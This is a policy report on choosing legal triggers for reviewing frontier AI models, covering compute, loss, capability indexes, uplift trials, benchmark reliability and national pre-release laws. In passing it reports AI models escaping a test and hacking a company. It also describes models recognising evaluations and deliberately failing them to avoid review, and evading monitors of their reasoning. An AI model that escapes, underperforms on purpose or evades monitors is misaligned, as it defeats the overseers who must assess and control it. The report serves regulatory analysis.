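Aviation law needs no special trigger because every new airliner design goes to the FAA. AI developers produce many models a year, and most are small or differ little from earlier ones, so a law has to specify which ones deserve a reviewer's time. A good measure rises with the danger, can be taken before anyone gets hurt, is easy to check, and is hard for a developer to manipulate. No measure available in 2026 does well on all four criteria.

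California's 2025 AI law contains a similar checklist. Each year the California Department of Technology must consider whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors to weigh, including how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

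A measurement taken just before release may come too late. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's AI safety law did not cover the incident.

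The table lists the main candidates, starting with those that a regulator could know earliest in a model's life.

| Measure | When it is first known | How an outsider could check it | Dangerous models it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Records of chips and cloud services | Efficiently trained ones |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Run the raw model on a secret text | Those that gained their abilities in later training |
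| Capability index | After training | Repeat the benchmarks | Specialists with modest overall scores |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | After training and days or months of tests | Repeat the tests | Those with dangers that nobody tested for |
| AI's share of AI research | While the company works | Inspect internal records | Those that are dangerous for other reasons |
| Developer's spending | When the company closes its accounts | Audit the accounts | Those from small companies |
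| Estimated risk | After tests and an analysis of threats | Redo the whole estimate | Those whose risk the analysts underestimate |

### Training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each weight and each token, training takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weight. A model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs:

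6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and engineers then count only that fraction.

This imaginary model is just below California's threshold of 10^26. But California also counts later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. If later training added 5 per cent, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

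Legislators chose compute partly because it used to predict ability well. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly, following a power law, as compute, data and the number of weights increase. The podcast CoRecursive uses this result to explain why adding more chips "just worked".

The two common thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, reflect the models that existed when officials wrote the rules, not evidence that danger begins at either number. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, low enough to include GPT-4. A US executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, above every model then known, so that it would apply first to the next generation.

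In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. A rule that required review only above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year, including some of its frontier models.

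The threshold might still have caught the strongest models. In a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and worried that dangerous models might soon need so little compute that nobody could police them by monitoring large data centres. A commenter replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. Anthropic has not given a figure for each model.

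Any fixed compute threshold will keep weakening as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in one year would need about 1.7 × 10^25 the next, and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after.

The same threshold can also become too broad. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more developers will cross it as chips get cheaper and investment grows. Some of their models will be ordinary by then. A regulator could have more models to review and still miss the ones that most need it.

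Developers can also keep a model's operation count low by training it on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. The smaller model gains some of the larger model's ability, but its count excludes the operations used to train the larger model unless the law requires including them. A model can also gain ability after training if its developer lets it compute for longer before it answers.

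Training compute remains useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against records of chips and electricity. If missing a dangerous model is worse than reviewing a harmless one, the threshold for review should be well below 10^26 operations.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing the trigger on what a model has learned, as measured by its pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. To measure the loss, developers test the model on text it has not seen and record the probability p it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model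 that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this one process, and that later methods mainly harness it. Tests for particular dangers can find only what someone thought to look for, but a general measure might give warning of abilities that nobody has anticipated.

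In the proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

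Models could reach such limits quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the earlier rate but less than seven weeks at the recent one, so reviewers would need to prepare their tests in advance.

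In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. These figures and those for four OpenAI models in the table appear in a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

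| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar lesson from GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two models had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. This suggests that most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training, though a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

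Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could manipulate the number. Changing the training method or test format can, at almost no cost, make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

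These objections concern a limit that developers may not cross. A trigger would only require them to submit the model for review, so it would give them less reason to redirect their research. But a trigger based on loss alone would still have missed o3, and developers could still manipulate the loss figure to avoid a review.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because each measures it on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If one model splits a passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.60, both have a total loss of 180. They predicted the passage equally well, but the second appears a third better when measured per token. A regulator could solve this by testing every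 model on the same secret text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

The two companies partly agree, since both would use more than one measure. Pachocki would also base his limits on "other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss but also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### A single scale for models and tests

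Kaplan's capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks. A simple average would not work, because developers run different tests on different models and old tests become too easy. The index instead uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is about:

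1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should get about 73 per cent on the easier benchmark and 27 per cent on the harder one. If another developer runs only the harder benchmark and its model also gets 27 per cent, that model also scores 150 on the index. The method can therefore work even when many results are missing, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

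A law could require review of any model that reaches a certain score. By Anthropic's figures, a threshold of 135 would have required review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, but not of GPT-4o or the two earlier Sonnets. It would have separated models that could not be distinguished by their pretraining loss.

A review threshold would need a rule for uncertain scores. In data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the law required review at 155, the model would be exempt based on its central estimate, even though its true capability might be above the threshold. Using the top of the interval instead would subject it to review. This rule would send more harmless models to review, but would also give developers a reason to supply more test results, since these narrow the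 interval.

The law would also have to name one version of the index. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the reference page *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Even within one version, new results can change old scores, because all the scores and benchmark difficulties are estimated together. A regulator could fix the difficulty ratings of a set of benchmarks for a year at a time, but it would have to replace benchmarks that became too easy or that developers had learned to game.

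An index has two larger weaknesses as a trigger. It is available only after a model has been trained, and it measures general ability, so a model that excels at designing proteins but does badly at everything else could score low and still be dangerous.

### Tests for particular dangers

Dangerous-capability evaluations test for such abilities directly. Several AI companies use them in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing severe risks. A company first names a capability that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then chooses tests, decides which results would suggest that a model has the capability, and specifies the safeguards the model would then need.

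For a biological weapon, the test may resemble the volunteer trial of the imaginary model Heron, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it.

OpenAI applied its framework this way when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The framework's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but as a precaution it treated the threshold as reached and added safeguards, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most sensitive functions.

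Such a threshold works as a trigger for review rather than a ban, and its great advantage over compute is that it is closely tied to a specific harm. However, the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, and it could be too optimistic at each step. The result also depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out a model's best performance. A hurried team that did too little of this could wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold.

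Trials with volunteers can take months. A law that used them as its first trigger would require them for every model, including translation programs and customer-service chatbots. They make more sense after a quicker measure has reduced the number of models to test.

### Measures of the company

Some dangers depend on what a company does with a model before release. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, capabilities might advance faster than people could check them. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced recommendations that would let the state cap this process. A cap or a review trigger would need a measure of how far the process has gone.

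The share of code that AI writes is easy to measure but can mislead. Suppose a research team spends 30 per cent of its time programming, and AI does 90 per cent of that work without supervision. The team saves 27 per cent of its time and works about 1.4 times as fast. A team whose AI wrote less code but chose better experiments might gain more.

Another approach is to watch whether capabilities are rising faster. In its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracked the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch index. A jump in the index is a reason to inspect a company's records, but it is not enough to show that AI caused the jump, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch found that the best scores on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and linked the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

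Inspectors would have to look at internal models. 机器之心 noticed that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The newest scored well above the best model Anthropic had released. A company could use such a model for research for months without triggering any review tied to release.

Money is easier to measure. California's 2025 law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A bill introduced in the state in December 2026 would use spending instead. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its restrictions would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

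Spending is probably the better of the two tests. A new company with $3 billion from investors and no customers could build a frontier model, but a revenue test would miss it. A company's spending also does not fall just because it learns to train each model more cheaply, so a spending test would still have covered the developer of those efficient Claude models. But the test identifies companies rather than models, so it would treat a large company's harmless models the same as its dangerous ones. It would also miss a small firm that built on someone else's published weights.

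### Levels of risk

Instead of using these indirect measures, a law could require review whenever the estimated risk exceeds a set level, as the FAA does with the permitted probability of a catastrophic failure. But Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung concluded in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They recommended using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

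A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a government tolerates an average of one successful biological attack in 10,000 years because of a particular model. Analysts think that between 10 and 1,000 people a year would try to use the model for an attack, and that each would have a chance of success between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected number of attacks a year is then between:

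10 × 1/100,000 = 0.0001 and 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

The low estimate just meets the standard, and the high one exceeds it by a factor of ten thousand, so a developer and a regulator could each defend a figure that suited them. The calculation is still useful for setting other thresholds, because it shows which abilities would raise the risk most. If the result depends mainly on how much the model helps a novice, the tests should measure that help.

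### A design in three steps

The measures that are easy to apply are crude, and the accurate ones take more work, so a law could use them in sequence. The following design is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative.

As a first step, before training, a developer would have to register any model expected to use more than 10^25 operations, including those used for earlier versions and for any larger model it learns from. A developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year would have to register all its general-purpose models.

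The second step would come when training ends, before the company's staff could use the model widely. Over two weeks, a third-party evaluator would run automated tests for hacking ability and dangerous knowledge of biology, and would calculate the model's capability index. The model would go to full review if it exceeded a deliberately low threshold on any of the dangerous-capability tests, or if the top of its index interval was above the score of every model that had already passed. The second condition addresses Pachocki's concern, because the most capable model yet may have abilities that no test covers.

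The third step would be the full review, including the volunteer trial with its limit of 5 percentage points. Heron might do poorly on the automated biology test but still go to full review because it had the highest index so far. It would then pass, because its effect is 2 points. Wren used 6 × 10^25 operations, so a 10^26 trigger did not cover it. Under these steps, it would have to register, the biology test would probably flag it, and its effect of 15 points would keep it off the market.

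The low threshold in the second step matters because nobody examines a model again after it passes screening. Suppose developers register 40 models a year, and five of them are dangerous. Screening costs $200,000 per model, and a full review costs $5 million. The table compares two possible thresholds.

| | Higher line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Models sent to full review each year | 8 | 16 |
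| Share of dangerous models caught | 90 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Dangerous models missed | One every 2 years | One every 10 years |
| Total cost per year | $48 million | $88 million |

The lower threshold would cost an extra $40 million a year and prevent four misses in a decade. Reviewing all 40 models in full would cost $200 million a year, and there might not be enough qualified reviewers.

In practice, nobody would know in advance what share of dangerous models the screening test would catch. The regulator could check by sending a few randomly chosen cleared models to full review. At four a year, it would have 40 results after ten years. Even if none of those models proved dangerous, by the rule of three up to 7.5 per cent of all cleared models could still be dangerous, so these checks could reveal a badly flawed screening test but not prove that a test was good.

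The first step would also need regular adjustment. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, then a year later a model as capable as Wren would need only 10^25 operations to train, and a small company could train one without registering it. The regulator could lower the threshold every year, though that would mean more registrations. It could also ask an outside organisation to measure the index of models already on the market and call in any that scored too high for review. That would work for a model that customers reach through the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but not for one whose weights are already public.

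## Whether benchmark scores are reliable enough to trigger a legal duty

In the three-step design, a model that scores below the screening thresholds goes on sale without a full review. Using scores this way assumes that a benchmark measures what a model can do, and that this ability makes a particular harm more likely. Both assumptions can be wrong. Luck or a poor test setup can distort the score, and a model that answers biology questions well may be little help to someone in a laboratory. A developer may also prefer a low score once a high one brings legal duties.

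### Luck

Suppose a law requires review of any model that solves at least 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The test has 100 tasks, which are a sample of all those the testers could have written. If a model would solve 45 per cent of all such tasks, its score will typically miss that figure by about one standard error:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The line is one standard error above the model's true rate, so the model will cross it by chance about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 55 per cent will fall short of the line just as often, which is the worse mistake for a trigger.

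With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and each of these mistakes happens less than once in 1,000 tests. The extra tasks have to be different, though, because ten slight variations on each of the original 100 would add little.

A regulator with only 100 good tasks can use a safety margin instead. To catch models that can solve half of all tasks, it could review any model that scores at least 40 per cent. It would then miss only about one in 44 models with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent, but would also review about half of those with a true rate of 40 per cent.

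Repeated testing helps if the law specifies how to combine the results. Suppose a model's true success rate is 55 per cent and its developer runs five different 100-task tests. If the developer may submit the lowest score, the model has a 58 per cent chance of scoring below the 50 per cent threshold. If the developer must submit the average, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

### One model, several scores

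In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The benchmark is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. It measures general problem-solving, not danger, but the model's results show how much a score can depend on the test setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the model reached 100 per cent only with a special setup. Mowshowitz quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in which the model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

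ARC Prize published more detailed results for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Testers can also set how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
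|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| Extra high | 59.3 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

If a law required review at 50 per cent, nine of these 12 results would trigger it and three would not, although all 12 come from the same model.

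OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. The setup discarded the model's reasoning, so it had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a single setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

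If a model scores higher with its developer's memory features than in the standard test, a legal review trigger should use the higher score. The purpose is to find out what people could do with the model, and customers will use it with those features. The standard score is still useful for comparing companies, and a large gap between the two scores is worth investigating.

The same example shows why elicitation matters. An evaluator who stopped at 13.3 per cent would have reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was bad at these games, when the low score was largely due to the test setup. In a test of hacking ability, the same mistake would have wrongly indicated that the model was safe. Such errors mostly make scores too low, because a poor setup can easily hide an ability but no setup can make a model succeed at tasks that are beyond it and its tools.

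A safety margin of a few points would not have helped here, since two settings almost tripled the score. A better remedy is to require a minimum effort from testers. They would use the settings and tools of the developer's own products, try several levels of reasoning, and report the best result. This did not require more computing in ARC Prize's tests, where the adapted runs cost $17,000 to $23,000 each and the standard ones $26,000 to $50,000. But testers cannot try every method, and someone may build better tools around the model after its release, so a regulator would need to repeat the test from time to time.

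### How quickly a line goes out of date

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1 per cent, according to its launch paper. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent by July and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent by November. If a legislator had chosen a threshold of 50 per cent in March, perhaps expecting it to last for years, models would have passed it within eight months, before an annual update was due.

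The trigger is supposed to send models that cross the threshold to review, so it has not failed if they cross it quickly. But once every new model scores close to 100 per cent, the benchmark cannot show which ones are more capable.

Leading models match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which major AI companies use to test whether models can carry out biological work that also requires programming. METR (2026) explains that companies could once help rule out a risk by showing that their models did worse than experts. That argument no longer works because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

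A law could let a technical body replace tests and change the score thresholds at a few weeks' notice, within limits the legislature sets. This would address slow rule-making, but someone would still have to write harder tests faster than models learn to pass them.

### Whether high scores mean real help

The second step in the argument is from capability to danger. Researchers can test it by comparing the results of people who use an AI model with those of people who do not. The difference is called uplift, and it varies greatly with the task.

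AI can make novices much more accurate on written and computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight benchmarks relevant to biological weapons. Those using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not using the models' full capabilities.

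*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from laboratory work. In the study, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet only 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

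Few people had predicted this. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Respondents expected success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it.

However, the trial does not show that AI was useless. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the control group, and the AI group generally got further through the steps of each task. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

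The result may also be out of date. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right pieces and method in their last attempt. Of those, 41 per cent succeeded. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

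Amazon's study of a model before its release shows that the quality of a model's answers can be a poor predictor of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 people with little or no relevant training planned imaginary attacks, with or without the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been made with the model's help. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the grading scale. The experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69 per cent of cases for chemical weapons and 68 per cent for radiological ones, but uplift was material only for radiological weapons. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the uplift results are indirect evidence. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded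 the thresholds in a second test.

In cybersecurity, the evidence changed within months. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* covers a trial from September 2025 to January 2026, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. The tools made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI. But Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concluded that by April 2026 AI had made cyberattacks possible for many more people, including those without special expertise. Agents can do much of the work, so the user needs less skill.

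These studies support treating a high benchmark score as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof of danger. They also suggest that a reassuring trial result should be relied on only for a limited time. METR, which helped run the laboratory trial, proposes new trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks still predict real uplift. Developers released four frontier models during the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million, and METR considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Developers would rely on benchmarks between trials and tighten their safeguards if the next trial found a problem. As METR acknowledges, this works only if a release can be reversed, which rules out models with public weights.

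### Leaked questions

A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found the exact questions from two of the benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those benchmarks. Questions that are available online can also end up in a model's training data.

The usual remedy is to keep the tasks secret. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks that it has not published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models in five private software environments. Some contained real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and nobody had yet fixed. No model could have read about those flaws in advance, but such flaws are laborious to find and become less useful for testing once someone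 publishes them. Results also differed substantially between types of flaw, so an average score could hide a dangerous ability to exploit one type.

When a high benchmark score triggers a review, leaks that raise scores are fairly harmless, since they cause unnecessary reviews. The greater risk is that a developer that knows the tasks could train its model to fail them and so avoid review. A model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can see each task the evaluator sends. Evaluators would therefore need to run the model on computers they control, or replace the tasks after each use.

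### Reasons to score low

Companies now want high scores. OpenAI advertised the 99.9 per cent result in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model scored 62.7 per cent on the benchmark's own software. If scores above 50 per cent triggered a long review, a developer would have a reason to prefer the standard setup with low reasoning effort, and could truthfully report 17.5 per cent.

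The way a benchmark counts refusals can decide whether a model's score triggers the duty. ABC-Bench excludes tasks that a model refuses to do, while Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero in one of their tests. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and solves 36 of the other 40. It scores 90 per cent by the first method and 36 per cent by the second. Attackers may find a way around the refusals, so a trigger should be based on the model's underlying ability. To measure that, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse.

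Independent testers who choose their own setup would remove most of these opportunities, but they would need full access to the model and enough time to use it well. A regulator could also compare the scores it receives with those in the company's advertising. Neither measure would reveal a model that its developer had secretly trained to fail, but inspecting training records and protecting employees who report such conduct might.

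A model may also tell a test apart from real use. Some system cards (developers' reports on how they tested a new model) from 2026 describe signs of this. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

Some scores are harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests, because it may deliberately fail them. Suppose a model can solve 65 per cent of a set of tasks, but recognises 30 per cent of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It will score about 45 per cent and avoid a review triggered at 50 per cent. A high score on secret tasks is still good evidence of ability, because a model cannot solve a hard problem by pretending. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

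Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or train a copy of the model on similar tasks to bring out hidden ability. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, though according to OpenAI's card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These methods can expose a model that is deliberately underperforming, but they can't prove that a model is showing its full ability.

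### Why a trigger tolerates more error than a pass standard

A high benchmark score is reliable enough to trigger mandatory review, but a low score is not reliable enough to exempt a model, because most of the serious errors in benchmarking (weak elicitation, refusals, deliberate failure) make a model look less capable than it is. A law should therefore also require review based on other criteria, such as training compute or the developer's spending, even if the model's benchmark score is low.

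Within those limits, a trigger can be wrong quite often. Gupta and colleagues distinguish a screening signal from a confirmed finding. In their study, expert-level instructions were a signal for all four kinds of weapon, but the trial confirmed material uplift for only one. Using that signal as a trigger would have led to four trials, one of which found a real problem, while using it as a pass standard would have blocked the model for all four kinds of weapon.

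A pass standard needs far more precise evidence. Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, passed because it raised volunteers' success rate by 2 percentage points, from 20 to 22 per cent, and the limit was 5 points. If each group had 75 volunteers attempting one problem each, that result would have been compatible with a true increase of up to about 13 points. Reviewers would need about 1,000 volunteers per group for the same result to rule out a true increase above 5 points with 95 per cent confidence. Giving each volunteer several problems would reduce the number needed, but less than proportionally, because a skilled volunteer tends to do well on all of them.

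A rule that passes any model with no statistically significant uplift would be worse, because a developer could pass more easily by running a smaller trial. The developer should instead have to show that the top of the plausible range of uplift is below the limit.

The comparison group also has to stay the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial compared Reflection's model Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, to estimate how much risk releasing Beam would add. This comparison is reasonable for a company assessing a single release, but as a legal standard it would let risk rise gradually, because each new model could pass if it was only slightly more helpful than the last.

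## What the law requires before an AI model is released

Among China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, only China requires a company to satisfy a regulator before it offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public, and China's tests mostly concern the content of the chatbot's answers. The EU requires notification, three US states require a published report, and the British and US governments test models that developers choose to submit. Yet in June 2026 the US government used a power meant for controlling exports to force two leading models off the market three days after their release.

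| Where | Main legal text | In force from | What the authority can do before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Refuse to accept the filing, which keeps the service from the public |
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Receive a notification and ask questions |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | Read a published report |
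| New York | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Read a published report |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 | Read a published report |
| US federal government | Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Test the model if the developer agrees |
| Britain | No statute on frontier models | – | Test the model if the developer agrees |

### China's filing and its pass rates

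China's Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly to include most public chatbots. The measures do not cover a model that a company only develops or uses internally.

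In China, "filing" works more like approval than notification. The provider sends its assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and gives officials access to the model. The officials run their own tests and pass the application to the national office. The provider can launch the service once the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted 346 services. A company that builds an app on a model the regulator has already accepted usually needs only a simpler local registration.

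China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, describes what the assessment should contain. It is formally only recommended, but regulators expect providers to meet it. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and two smaller sets to test when the model refuses to answer.

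| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
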